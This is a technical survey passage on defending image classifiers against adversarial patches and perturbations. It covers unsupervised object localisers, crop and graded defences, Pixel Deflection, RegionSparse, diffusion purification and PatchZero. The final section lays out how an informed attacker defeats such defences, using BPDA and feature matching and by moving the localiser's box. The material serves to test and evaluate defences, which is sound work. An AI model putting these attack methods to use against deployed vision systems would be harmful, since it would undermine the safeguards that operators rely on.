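Lin and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, adding DINOv3's noise pattern to DINO's keys. DINO's CorLoc fell to DINOv3's level once the pattern's share of the variance was similar to its share in DINOv3. The pattern lowered CorLoc just as much when its positions were shuffled, which suggests that the damage comes from the directions' share of the variance and not from the shape of the waves. This is fairly strong evidence for the diagnosis. But the correction only brings the best DINOv3 network level with DINO, so it is mainly useful to someone who already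 has a reason to run DINOv3.

Lin and colleagues blame the training task that DINOv2 and DINOv3 add, which is to predict the features of hidden tiles. This task trains a network to make strong predictions about content it has not received, and these predictions then appear in its response to noise. DINO's task only compares whole views of a picture through the class token. To test this explanation, they trained two small transformers from scratch that differed only in the extra task. The network with the extra task scored 5.6 points lower in CorLoc, although it was better at classifying images by their nearest neighbours (69.7% against 66.3%). Across 24 networks from 11 families, the share of the noise response that recurred from one noise image to the next was 0.48 to 0.96 with such a task and 0.08 to 0.24 without it. A builder considering a new network can run the same noise test in minutes,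 before labelling any boxes.

### Selecting attention heads

In *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the boxes by choosing which attention heads to use. TokenCut joins the keys of all the heads in the last layer. On 4,000 MS-COCO images, the researchers found that 4 of those 12 heads contributed mostly noise, while several heads in earlier layers separated objects well.

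Object-DINO computes how similar the tiles are to each other in every head of every layer, separately from the queries, keys and values, and averages the three results. It then groups the heads into five clusters by these averaged similarities and keeps the cluster with the most heads from the last layer. TokenCut runs on the combined similarities of the heads in that cluster.

| Network and method | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO20K |
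|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, TokenCut | 26.0 | 30.3 | 19.8 |
| DINOv3, with Object-DINO | 30.8 | 36.0 | 23.4 |
| DINOv2, TokenCut | 16.2 | 18.3 | 11.9 |
| DINOv2, with Object-DINO | 25.7 | 30.7 | 19.7 |

The gains start from very low scores, and even the improved scores are less than half of what DINO achieves with plain TokenCut. Most of DINOv3's gain came from the earlier layers. Selecting heads only within the last layer added 1.5 points on VOC07, compared with 4.8 for the full method.

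Lin and colleagues tested Object-DINO on their six networks, where it changed CorLoc on VOC07 by between −5.0 and +6.0 points. Their analysis suggests that choosing heads can work for DINOv3, where the noise pattern is mostly in a few heads of the last layer. For the base network, the single head with the least noise pattern reached 71.5% on held-out VOC07 images, compared with 67.8% for the full correction. In DINOv2 the pattern is spread over all the heads, and no single head did better than using them all.

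### What CorLoc leaves out

CorLoc's overlap threshold of 0.5 is a reasonable test of whether a method has found an object. But a classifier needs most of the object's pixels, and a defence also needs the box to be small. The region fraction r measures the size of the box. A second measure, coverage, is needed for the share of the object's area inside the box.

This example again uses the 123 by 123 pixel object in the 224 by 224 pixel image, and assumes that the object fills its true box. One localiser returns a box 123 pixels high and 62 wide that lies entirely on the object. Another returns a 175 by 175 pixel box centred on the object.

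| Box | Intersection over union | CorLoc | Coverage | Region fraction r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 by 62 | 7,626 / 15,129 = 0.504 | correct | 50% | 0.15 |
| 175 by 175 | 15,129 / 30,625 = 0.494 | wrong | 100% | 0.61 |

CorLoc accepts the box that cuts off half the object and rejects the one that contains all of it. The intersection over union can't exceed the fraction of the true box that the predicted box covers, so a box that CorLoc counts as correct is only guaranteed to contain more than half of the true box. If the object has an irregular outline, such as a bird with one wing raised, the predicted box can contain an even smaller share of the object's pixels.

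CorLoc is also too lenient when an image contains several objects, because a match with any of them counts. If the label is "bicycle" and the box fits the rider, the box counts as correct even though the classifier receives the wrong crop.

The papers compared here report CorLoc but not coverage, so a builder will have to measure coverage on test images with hand-drawn boxes, which ImageNet has. The localiser itself still needs no labels. Average coverage would hide the failures that matter, so it is more useful to report the share of images with coverage above, say, 95%, together with the typical region fraction.

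### How missed objects limit clean accuracy

If q is the share of images on which the box keeps the object, a the classifier's accuracy on those images and b its accuracy on the rest, the accuracy of the whole system without any attack is

A = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Suppose accuracy is a = 84% when the box is correct, about what a good vision transformer reaches on ImageNet, and b = 20% when the box is wrong, because a clipped object or its surroundings are sometimes enough to identify the label. If the box is correct for q = 68.8% of images, which is TokenCut's CorLoc on VOC07, overall accuracy is 0.688 × 84 + 0.312 × 20 = 64.0%. Wrong boxes therefore lower accuracy by 20 points even without an attack. If b were 50%, accuracy would still be only 73.4%.

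CorLoc is a poor estimate of q because it rejects some boxes that are only too large and accepts some that cut the object. ImageNet may also be easier than VOC07, since FALcon, the cropping system that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, lost only about 3 points on clean ImageNet images. But the requirement is strict on any dataset. To lose no more than one point with these values, (1 − q) × 64 must be at most 1, so the box must keep the object in at least 98.4% of images. PatchCleanser lost about one point of clean accuracy on whole images, so a cropped version would need a localiser of roughly this quality to match it.

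### What a margin buys

Enlarging every box by a fixed margin raises coverage, but it adds background and, with double-masking, requires more masks. The table assumes a 123-pixel box in the centre of the image that is off by 20 or 40 pixels both horizontally and vertically. The masks are 64 pixels wide and 33 pixels apart, as before.

| Margin on each side (pixels) | Region fraction r | Masks | Coverage, box off by 20 pixels | Coverage, box off by 40 pixels |
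|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 9 | 70% | 46% |
| 10 | 0.41 | 16 | 84% | 57% |
| 20 | 0.53 | 16 | 100% | 70% |
| 30 | 0.67 | 25 | 100% | 84% |
| 40 | 0.82 | 36 | 100% | 100% |

Without a margin, the box that is 20 pixels off has an intersection over union of 0.54, so it counts as correct under CorLoc even though it misses 30% of the object.

A margin of 20 pixels needs no more masks than a margin of 10, so the builder can use the larger one unless the extra background matters. Tolerating an error of 40 pixels takes all 36 masks, which removes the saving. A builder could choose the margin by enlarging the boxes on the labelled test images until enough of them reach the required coverage, then check whether the remaining saving is worth the effort.

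Adding a margin only corrects boxes that are roughly in the right place. It doesn't help when the box is around the wrong object, and it helps little with the boxes that DINOv2 and DINOv3 place along the image border when the object is in the other half of the image.

### Images on which the boxes fail

Localisers do best on photographs of one object against a distinct background. On 5,794 test photographs of birds, the corrected base versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 both reached a CorLoc of 95.0%, up from 76.6% and 78.1% before the correction. This kind of defence therefore suits a classifier of bird species much better than a classifier of street scenes.

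Crowded scenes lower the score by a similar amount whichever features are used. Between VOC12 and COCO20K, CorLoc drops by 13.3 points for TokenCut with the small DINO network, 14.4 for the largest DINOv3 and 14.7 for the corrected base DINOv3. LOST, a different method, also drops by 13.3. Better features have so far not reduced this drop. Rawlekar and colleagues acknowledge that their method separates the foreground from the background but cannot divide the foreground into individual objects.

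When an image contains several separate objects, it is hard to choose between them. Docherty and colleagues clustered DINOv2's features and drew boxes around the foreground clusters. They reached 55.4% on VOC07 with a single box per image, and 71.8% when any of several boxes could count. So on about one image in six, one of the several boxes fit an object but the single box did not.

Large objects are also difficult to locate. On close-ups, LOST and TokenCut can return the background. Docherty and colleagues' method does not assume that objects are small, but it often splits a large one into parts, such as the head and body of an animal or the doors of a car. They reduced the problem by drawing one box around the largest connected foreground area. If a defence cropped to a car door, the region fraction would look excellent but the classifier would have little information, so builders should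 not judge a localiser by the region fraction alone.

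## Applying a defence inside the located region

Once the localiser returns a box, the builder has to decide how to treat the pixels inside and outside it. A hard crop discards the pixels outside the box and usually enlarges the rest to fill the classifier's input. A mask blanks the pixels outside the box and leaves the object at its original size and position. A graded treatment keeps the whole image but cleans or disturbs one region more strongly than the other.

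The choice depends first on the threat. A crop or a mask removes a patch in the background. A graded treatment has to be mild enough to keep the region it treats less strongly recognisable, so a patch there will probably survive. A graded treatment makes more sense against small perturbations, because they also cover the object and the defence has to clean it too.

The choice also determines how much a slightly wrong box costs. If the 123 by 123 box in the running example is 20 pixels too far right and 20 too low, 4,520 of the object's 15,129 pixels lie outside it, and the same number of background pixels lie inside. The treatments handle these pixels differently:

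| Treatment | Object pixels outside the box | Background pixels inside the box | Patch in the background, outside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard crop | Lost | Reach the classifier, enlarged | Removed |
| Mask | Lost, and the object ends at a straight artificial edge | Reach the classifier unchanged | Removed |
| Graded, stronger inside | Kept, with less cleaning | Cleaned more than necessary | Mostly intact |
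| Graded, stronger outside | Kept, with more disturbance | Disturbed less than intended | Partly disturbed |

A graded treatment therefore loses much less accuracy on clean images when the box is bad. In the earlier calculation, cropping to TokenCut's boxes gave only 64.0% accuracy, assuming 20% accuracy on images with a bad box. If a graded treatment kept accuracy on those images at 80%, the total would be 82.8%. The 80% is also an assumption, but a classifier that still receives the whole object should lose far less accuracy than one that receives part of it.

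### Disturbing the background more than the object

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, the 2018 paper that objected to cropping, treats the background more roughly than the object. The idea is that most attacks spread their changes over the whole picture, while classifiers rely mainly on the object, so a defence can scramble background pixels without losing much. It works as follows:

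1. The classifier processes the image, and the defence computes a class-activation map for each of the five highest-scoring labels. Such a map shows which parts of the image contributed to a given label. The defence averages the five maps, with each counting half as much as the one before, and scales the result so that its highest value is 1.
2. It picks a pixel at random and looks up the map's value there.
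3. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the map's value is lower, it replaces the pixel with a randomly chosen one from a small surrounding window. A pixel with a value of 0.9 is therefore replaced one time in ten, and a pixel with a value of 0.1 nine times in ten.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a hundred times, then smooths the image with a wavelet filter, which removes fine detail that is unusual in natural photographs.

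This localiser needs ImageNet's class labels but no bounding boxes. The defence averages five maps because an attack changes the top label, and the map for a wrong label may highlight the wrong place. In the paper's tests, the wrong label was the one ranked second for the clean image 38% of the time, and it was often a closely related class, such as African elephant for Indian elephant. That pattern holds for attacks that accept any wrong label. An attacker who wants a particular, unrelated label has no reason to preserve the other top labels.

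The tests used a ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs that it labelled correctly before the attack. FGSM takes a single step in the direction that increases the network's error, and IGSM takes several. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for a very small change that is just enough to make the network mislabel the image. The accuracies with the defence are based on majority votes over ten random runs. The last two columns come from a separate comparison without the wavelet filter.

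| Attack | Accuracy without defence (%) | Accuracy with defence (%) | Attacks undone, pixels replaced anywhere (%) | Attacks undone, pixels chosen with the map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98.9 | – | – |
| FGSM | 20.0 | 81.5 | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| IGSM | 14.1 | 83.7 | 88.0 | 91.2 |
| DeepFool | 26.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 91.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 4.8 | 98.0 | 93.1 | 95.2 |

The map contributed little. Choosing pixels with it undid about 1.5 percentage points more attacks on average than choosing them without it, and slightly fewer with DeepFool. Nearly all the recovery came from replacing about one pixel in a thousand, anywhere in the image. An attack that fails after such a small change must have only barely succeeded, like the minimal perturbations in the 2015 foveation experiments.

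### How an informed attacker broke Pixel Deflection

The paper described its attacks as white-box because the attacker knew the classifier's weights, although the attacker did not know about the defence. It predicted that replacement would withstand a better-informed attacker because replacement is non-differentiable.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested this on the inventors' released code, using PGD with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). With BPDA, the attacker runs the real defence to get the classifier's answer, but substitutes a smooth approximation for the non-differentiable step when computing the gradient. For a defence that changes a hundred pixels, even assuming it changes nothing would be a good approximation.

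The defended classifier's accuracy fell to 0% when each pixel value was changed by at most 4 out of 255, a tighter limit than in the original tests. Athalye and Carlini could also make the classifier give a wrong label of their choice 97% of the time. Because the defence is random, they counted a success only if the classifier gave the chosen label in at least nine runs out of ten.

The original evaluation omitted the tests that mattered. It left out PGD on the grounds that the attack did not scale well to large images, and attacks with a chosen label on the grounds that they are harder to produce and easier to defend against. Athalye and Carlini did both on ImageNet using only existing techniques. They also argue that robustness to an attacker unaware of the defence has no practical use. In their earlier work, they had defined this attacker only as an extremely weak case, to show that some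 defences fail even against it.

Their description of Pixel Deflection covers the random replacement and the denoising but not the activation map, so their result doesn't show how easily an attacker could move the map. The attack succeeded by optimising only the final label.

### Sparse coding on the object

*RegionSparse*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, instead applies its defence more strongly to the object than to the background. They noticed that the pixels with the most influence on the classifier lie on or near the object, so cleaning that region should remove most of the attack's effect while damaging less of the picture.

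Zhang and colleagues' localiser needs no labels or training. It computes how sharply brightness changes from left to right and from top to bottom at each pixel, and subtracts the second value from the first. It then turns the result into a black-and-white image, cleans up the shapes with standard filters and takes the remaining outline as the object's boundary. This is much faster than running a transformer. But the subtraction favours vertical edges, so the region would probably shift towards a picket fence behind a smooth grey cat. They do not report how often the region matches the object.

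Inside the region, the system applies sparse coding. It approximates each small tile of the image by adding up a few patterns from a fixed dictionary learned from smoothed tiles of clean photographs. Anything these patterns cannot represent disappears. Outside the region, the system applies a bilateral filter, a mild smoothing that preserves edges.

A tile of four pixels in a row shows how this works. Suppose the dictionary contains these patterns:

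- a = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, an even brightness
- b = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, a step from bright to dark
- c = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, a fine stripe

The tile (100, 100, 60, 60) equals 160a + 40b. An attack that adds (4, −4, 4, −4) turns it into 160a + 40b + 8c. If the system keeps only the two largest terms, it drops 8c and restores the original tile exactly.

An attacker who knows the dictionary can instead add (4, 4, −4, −4), which changes each pixel just as much. The tile becomes 160a + 48b, and the system keeps both terms, so the whole perturbation passes through. Zhang and colleagues assume in their theoretical argument that the perturbation lies almost entirely outside what the dictionary can express. This assumption may hold for an attacker who doesn't know about the dictionary, but an informed attacker can violate it.

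The tests used Inception v3 and ImageNet images that it labelled correctly. In the main tests, the attacker knew the network but not the defence. An iterated gradient attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 15% with changes of up to 2 brightness levels and to 0% with 14 or 22. With RegionSparse, accuracy under these attacks was 78%, 70% and 67% respectively. RegionSparse also lowered accuracy on clean images from 100% to 84%.

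Removing the mild background filter lowered accuracy under the same attack, with changes of up to 10 levels, from 72.5% to 54.4%, and lowered it by 5 to 25 points under three other attacks. The paper's text reports a gain of up to 10% from its smoothing steps, which is less than its own chart shows. Some of the drop without the filter may come from perturbations in the background. The filter also softens the visible seam between the coded region and the rest of the image, and that seam could itself confuse the classifier.

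Zhang and colleagues write that RegionSparse remains effective against an attacker with access to the defence. They argue that the split into two regions makes the system non-differentiable and that coding tile by tile makes gradients hard to compute. They report no test of this. Pixel Deflection had relied on much the same argument.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Shrivastava and Tuzel (2018) did run such a test on a closely related method in *Divide, Denoise, and Defend against Adversarial Attacks*. Their method applies sparse coding to the whole image. In theory, describing each 16 by 16 pixel tile with four patterns should let the classifier tolerate perturbations up to eight times as large. When the attacker did not know the defence, their ResNet-50 had 58.7% to 64.4% accuracy against DeepFool, depending on the settings. When the attacker used BPDA, accuracy fell to 13.0%. Choosing randomly among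 the dictionary's patterns for each image raised it to 34.3% at the best setting.

Restricting the coding to the object is unlikely to make it harder to attack, so it is more reasonable to expect roughly these lower figures from RegionSparse than 67 to 78%. But the networks and attacks differ, and nobody seems to have measured it.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also use location, but only when they build the dictionary, so their defence needs no localiser at run time. They use saliency maps to find the parts of the training photographs that most influence the classifier and take more tiles from those parts, which raised accuracy by 4% compared with choosing tiles at random. An attacker cannot move these regions, because they are chosen before the system receives any attacked image.

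### Repainting the influential areas

CIIDefence (2019) repaints the small areas of the image that most influence the classifier's decision. It finds them with class-activation maps, so its localiser, like Pixel Deflection's, depends on a classifier trained with labels. Repainting is the most drastic of the graded treatments because it discards a region's pixels and fills the gap from the surroundings.

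A repainting defence has to work on small areas, because repainting the localiser's whole box would erase the object and leave only background from which to reconstruct it. The box can therefore at most limit where the defence looks for smaller areas to repaint.

A patch that dominates the activation map may even help this kind of defence. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) reports that in an attacked image, the patch replaces the original object as the most salient region. Repainting that region would remove the patch. The paper's own defence is designed to remove the patch. A trained network locates it by its abrupt edges and abnormally large feature values, and a second component repaints it.

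### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification cleans an image with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures by removing a little of the noise at a time. The defence first adds random noise to the image it receives:

x(t) = √ᾱ(t) · x + √(1 − ᾱ(t)) · n

Here n is random noise, and ᾱ(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result.

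The added noise masks the perturbation. If √ᾱ is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, a perturbation with an epsilon of 8 brightness levels shrinks to at most 0.056, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.44, nearly eight times as much. The model can't recover the perturbation, so it fills in what natural photographs usually contain. Large shapes survive because they extend over many pixels. With more noise, the object's own details also start to disappear, and the model may replace them with those of something else.

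Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, try to avoid this trade-off with region-dependent noise. They add strong noise where the classifier pays most attention and weak noise elsewhere. Their mask comes from the classifier's own activations:

1. In each of the network's main blocks (a ResNet-50 has four), the defence combines the strengths of all the feature channels at each position into one number.
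2. It enlarges this map to the size of the image and normalises it.
3. It marks the positions above a threshold. A pixel belongs to the mask M if any of the blocks marks it.

This localiser depends on labels indirectly, because the classifier was trained with them, but it uses neither boxes nor a map for a particular label. It needs only one pass through the classifier.

The starting image is M ⊙ x(t_l) + (1 − M) ⊙ x(t_s), where t_l is the higher noise level and t_s the lower one. The model cannot denoise this image in the usual way, because it expects the same amount of noise everywhere. Pei and colleagues therefore begin at the higher level and treat the mask as a gap to be repainted. At each step, the pixels inside the mask come from the diffusion model, and those outside are the received image with the right amount of noise for that step. Once the level has fallen to t_s, the whole image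 is equally noisy and ordinary denoising finishes the job. (The formula and pseudocode in the paper swap the two regions at the repainting stage, which contradicts the explanation and would matter to anyone copying them.)

With this simple version, the repainted areas matched their surroundings in texture, but their content did not make sense. The known remedy is to add noise again and repeat each step about 20 times, so that the two regions can adjust to each other. Pei and colleagues replace the repeats with a single larger jump back and forth. For one 32 by 32 pixel image and 10 denoising steps, this reduced time from 64 to 7 seconds and memory from 27.4 to 3.4 gigabytes.

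Restricting purification to a region saves no computation here, because the denoising network still processes the whole image at every step. The jump adds a second call at each step, so the method needs about twice as many calls as uniform purification with the same number of steps. Running the diffusion model only on a crop would save little if the system then enlarged the crop, as with the classifier.

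### Results with region-dependent noise

The table gives Pei and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, including their figures for earlier methods. One of these, DiffPure, adds the same noise everywhere. A noise level of 0 means no noise.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD, epsilon 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, noise level 0.2 | 73.96 | 40.63 |
| DiffPure, noise level 0.3 | 72.85 | 48.24 |
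| DiffPure, noise level 0.4 | 61.71 | 41.67 |
| Best earlier purification method | 73.98 | 56.54 |
| Region-dependent noise, 0.4 in the mask and 0.2 elsewhere | 74.51 | 60.06 |
| Best adversarially trained network in the comparison | 63.86 | 39.11 |

The DiffPure rows show the trade-off, since level 0.2 leaves too much of the perturbation and level 0.4 degrades the image. Combining the two levels gave much better accuracy under attack than either alone, with no loss of accuracy on clean images.

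This attack was far stronger than those used on Pixel Deflection or RegionSparse. The attacker knew about the purification and computed gradients through it. Because the noise differs between runs, the attacker averaged the gradient over 20 runs at every step of PGD. With 200 steps, as on CIFAR-10, this takes 4,000 purifications per image, which explains why the tests covered only 512 images. On ImageNet the attack ran for 20 steps, and the gradient came from a substitute for the denoising process that needed less compute. A longer attack with a more accurate gradient might well lower the 60.06%.

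On CIFAR-10, the method's accuracy depended heavily on the attack. With a WideResNet-28-10 network and an epsilon of 8, it kept 80.45% accuracy against AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks, but only 59.38% against PGD with averaging. AutoAttack was the more damaging of the two for adversarially trained networks, the best of which kept 63.38% under AutoAttack and 65.93% under PGD. Comparing the lower score for each defence puts adversarial training 4 points ahead, although its clean accuracy was lower (88.54% against 93.16%). Pei and colleagues emphasise the comparison with other purification methods, where they improved on the best earlier result by about 2.5 points under PGD and 3.4 under AutoAttack. Under a BPDA attack, two earlier methods did slightly better than theirs, with about 88.4% against 86.7%.

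It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from putting the strong noise in the right place. Pei and colleagues varied the size of the mask and the layers that produce it. A smaller mask raised clean accuracy but removed less of the perturbation, and leaving out any one of the four blocks lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.5 to 1.8 points. They did not test a mask of the same size in random positions, which would have shown whether location matters. In Pixel Deflection, the equivalent comparison showed that location hardly mattered.

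### What a builder can use

These results do not show that a box from LOST, TokenCut or FOUND would improve any of the treatments. RegionSparse's edge filter is the only localiser here that works without labels, and it has no learned features. The maps in the other systems mark the areas that influence the classifier, which may cover just a dog's face, whereas a box would cover the whole dog. Replacing Pei and colleagues' mask with such a box would put strong noise on the entire object. This could reduce clean accuracy, as DiffPure lost about 12 points at noise level 0.4 compared with level 0.2, and the builder would have to choose the noise levels again.

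The most useful idea to copy is a graded design, in which even the weaker treatment offers some protection. If an attacker moved Pei and colleagues' mask entirely off the object, the object would still receive noise at level 0.2. DiffPure kept 40.63% accuracy at that level, which gives a rough idea of what would remain. With a crop, an attacker who moves the box off the object leaves the classifier with nothing to recognise. Defending against patches still requires the builder to crop or mask the image, though, and none of these graded systems shows how to make that step less all-or-nothing.

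Combining the regional treatment with an adversarially trained classifier also looks promising. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the combination reached 91% accuracy on clean images and 76% under the strongest iterated attack, compared with 84% and 67% for RegionSparse alone and 83% and 42% for adversarial training alone. Vaishnavi and colleagues likewise found that masks helped much more when the network already had some resistance to attack. However, Zhang and colleagues trained on single-step FGSM examples, a weak form of adversarial training, so the gain may be smaller with stronger adversarial training.

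To check whether the localiser helps, a builder should also run the same treatment on the whole image, on a random region of the same size and on the true box from hand-drawn annotations. The first two runs show whether location matters, and the third shows how much more the defence could gain from better boxes. Each run should be tested against an attacker who knows the treatment and averages over its randomness, since Pixel Deflection fell from as high as 98% to 0% once the attacker knew the treatment.

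Tests must also let the attacker target the region itself. Pei and colleagues, who ran the most demanding tests of the group, describe no attack aimed at their mask. The threshold that creates the mask blocks gradients, so ordinary PGD would change the mask only by accident. But the mask comes from the classifier's internal activations, which the attacker is already changing.

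## How an attacker who knows the system attacks the localiser

Anyone who builds a cropping defence should test it by attacking it. The test starts from a written threat model that fixes either the patch size or epsilon. The attacker knows the localiser, the margin around the box, the treatment inside the crop and the classifier, and may choose the patch's position as well as its pixels. The tester then decides what the attack should do to the box.

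### Four aims for the box

An attack can move the localiser's box off the object, shrink it onto a decoy, enlarge it, or leave it unchanged and target the classifier from inside it. In the table, the 123 by 123 object is in the top left corner of the 224 by 224 image, and a 32 by 32 patch is in the bottom right corner. The patch is inside the original box only in the last row.

| Aim | Box after the attack | Coverage | Region fraction r | Patch's share of the classifier's input |
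|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the box | 123 by 123, bottom right corner | 3% | 0.30 | 7% |
| Shrink it onto a decoy | 32 by 32, on the patch | 0% | 0.02 | 100% |
| Enlarge it | Whole image | 100% | 1.00 | 2% |
| Leave it alone | Unchanged | 100% | 0.30 | 7% |

Shrinking the crop to the patch gives the attacker the most control, because the classifier then receives only the patch. The patch may not need an adversarial pattern to fool the classifier. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) points out that a large enough picture of a real toaster produces the answer "toaster", just as an adversarial patch does. Any picture on the patch is large enough after the crop.

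Moving the box removes the object from the classifier's input, but doesn't determine which wrong label the classifier returns. Enlarging the box does little harm to accuracy by itself, since the object stays inside, but it lets a background patch back in and increases the computation needed for double-masking.

### One objective for both components

The attacker can combine the aims in one function and search for the altered image x′ that makes it as large as possible:

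J(x′) = α · L_cls(f(D(crop(x′, g(x′)))), y) + (1 − α) · L_loc(x′)

L_cls measures the classifier's error on the true label y. L_loc measures how close the localiser's output is to the box the attacker wants, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. With α = 1 the attacker targets only the label, and with α = 0 only the box.

Many attacks need only one of the terms. If the defence only crops and the attacker may perturb every pixel slightly, the classifier term is enough. The attacker holds the box fixed, computes the perturbation through the crop, and checks that the localiser still returns the same box. In the 2015 foveation experiments, this attack lowered AlexNet's accuracy to 1.75%.

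An attack that uses a background patch needs the localiser term in its loss. While the patch is outside the box, its pixels don't reach the classifier, so the gradient of L_cls with respect to them is zero and PGD never improves the patch. A tester who attacks with L_cls alone will therefore find the defence perfect. If the attacker only needs a wrong label, moving the box is often enough. An attacker who wants a particular label can keep α = 0 until the box includes the patch, then raise α.

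If the defence uses double-masking inside the crop and the box can't move, no patch of the assumed size can change the label of a certified image, so the localiser is the obvious target. The attacker needs both terms throughout only when the defence inside the crop makes attacks harder but not impossible, as with purification or adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues advise against extra loss terms unless the attack fails without them. In all thirteen of their cases, the attack that worked was simpler than the adaptive attacks the defence's inventors had tried. Even if an attacker must fool several components at once, the system may not be much safer. In an early test, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) combined several weak defences and detectors, and an adaptive attacker fooled them all at once with little distortion.

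L_loc also has to be consistent, which for Tramèr and colleagues means that a higher loss always makes a stronger attack. Intersection over union does not meet this condition. CorLoc rejects the 175 by 175 box discussed earlier, although the box contains the entire object. An attack that only tries to lower CorLoc could produce thousands of such boxes without changing a label. Coverage is a better target for attacks that move or shrink the box, and the region fraction is a better target for attacks that enlarge it.

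### Getting gradients past the yes-or-no decisions

A pixel can affect the label by changing the content of the crop or by changing the box b. The gradient therefore has two parts:

dL/dx = ∂L/∂x (with the box fixed) + ∂L/∂b · db/dx

The first part is easy to compute because cropping and resizing are linear. The second part is zero for almost every image because LOST, TokenCut, FOUND and MOST move the box only in jumps. The attacker can replace the second part in three ways.

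The simplest is to stop before the jumps and attack the tokens' key vectors, which change smoothly with the pixels. Tramèr and colleagues found that matching features works well against many defences that try to detect attacks. Applied to a localiser, the attacker picks another photograph x\*, whose box lies where the attacker wants it, and minimises

Σ_p ‖k_p(x′) − k_p(x\*)‖²

where k_p is the key vector of token p. LOST and TokenCut compute the box from the keys alone, so if the keys match closely enough, every later decision comes out the same and the box moves to the new place. The attacker never has to differentiate those decisions. However, matching all 196 tokens is more than the attack needs, and a small patch may not manage it. The attacker can then match only the tokens on the object and the decoy.

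A second way is to replace each decision with a smooth function. For LOST, the attacker can replace the count of similar tokens with

d̃_p = Σ_q σ(f_p·f_q / T)

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and T controls its steepness. The attack lowers d̃ for a decoy token until it becomes the seed. LOST makes this fairly easy because a single token decides where the search begins. Wang and colleagues found the map of these degrees noisy even on ordinary pictures, and *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) reports that choosing a seed on the object becomes harder when the features mostly reflect local appearance.

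The attacker needs no substitute for FOUND until its last steps, since they can raise or lower each token's probability directly. The same should apply to MOVE, which, according to *Box-based Refinement for Weakly Supervised and Unsupervised Localization Tasks* (2023), trains a segmentation network on DINO's features. TokenCut is harder to attack because the gradient of an eigenvector involves dividing by the gap between its eigenvalue and each of the others, so it becomes huge and unreliable when any of these gaps is close to zero. Increasing the tiny weight ε in the smooth version should help.

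Whichever substitute the attacker uses, only the original localiser can show whether the attack worked.

### Backward-pass approximation and PatchZero

The third way is BPDA, which defeated Pixel Deflection. It runs the real system forwards and uses the smooth substitute only to compute the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that using the substitute in both directions was far less effective against one defence and useless against another. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

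The most common substitute is the identity, which treats the defence as if it returned the image unchanged. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes this as the usual choice for attacking purification. It suits a purifier because the output resembles the input. The identity is a poor substitute for a crop because it ignores the box, and because a crop changes the position and size of everything in the image. A tester could instead run the real crop in the forward pass and compute the gradient as if the defence had multiplied the image by a soft mask that fades out around the box.

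*PatchZero*, by Xu, Xiao and colleagues, gives a useful example of such a test. PatchZero looks for the patch instead of the object, but it also depends on a mask that an attacker can change. A trained network estimates the probability that each pixel is genuine. The system replaces every pixel whose probability is below 0.5 with the dataset's average pixel value, then passes the resulting image to the classifier.

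Suppose a pixel in the patch has a probability of 0.4. Raising it to 0.41 doesn't change the mask, so the true gradient is zero. Xu and colleagues replace the threshold with a sigmoid when computing the gradient. With σ(10(p − 0.5)), for example, the slope at 0.4 is about 2, so the attack has a useful gradient for raising the probability. At 0.01 the slope is only 0.07, and the attack makes little progress on pixels to which the detector gives such low probabilities. A tester should therefore try several steepnesses. Xu and colleagues believe the identity, which another patch-removal defence used at this step, gives a weaker attack than the sigmoid.

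One attacker used gradients only from the classifier, and the other used BPDA to include the patch detector. The patches covered 2% of each ImageNet photograph and 9% of each image in RESISC-45, a collection of aerial and satellite pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column shows accuracy when the system knows exactly where the patch is. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

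| Images and attack | No defence | PatchZero, classifier gradients only | PatchZero, BPDA | True mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, PGD | 14.35 | 75.60 | 55.46 | 81.42 |
| ImageNet, AutoPGD | 9.40 | 76.80 | 70.02 | 81.34 |
| RESISC-45, PGD | 3.0 | 87.5 | 81.2 | 87.8 |
| RESISC-45, AutoPGD | 1.7 | 85.0 | 76.4 | 87.2 |

PatchZero's accuracy on ImageNet under PGD fell another 20 points when the attack included the detector, even though Xu and colleagues had trained the detector on BPDA attacks. They had to train it in two stages because an untrained detector produces random gradients, which mislead the attack. They began with patches computed on the classifier alone and switched to BPDA later. They report that training stabilised and the patches stopped becoming more destructive. This is encouraging, but it only covers the attack they trained against.

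Some of the remaining accuracy may also be due to limits of the test. AutoPGD did more damage than PGD to the undefended classifier, but less to PatchZero under BPDA on ImageNet. This is probably partly because AutoPGD could change each patch pixel by only 30% of the brightness range, while PGD could use the full range. Both attacks ran for 100 steps with the patch in a random place. An attacker who can set the pixels freely would use the full range and also look for the best position for the patch.

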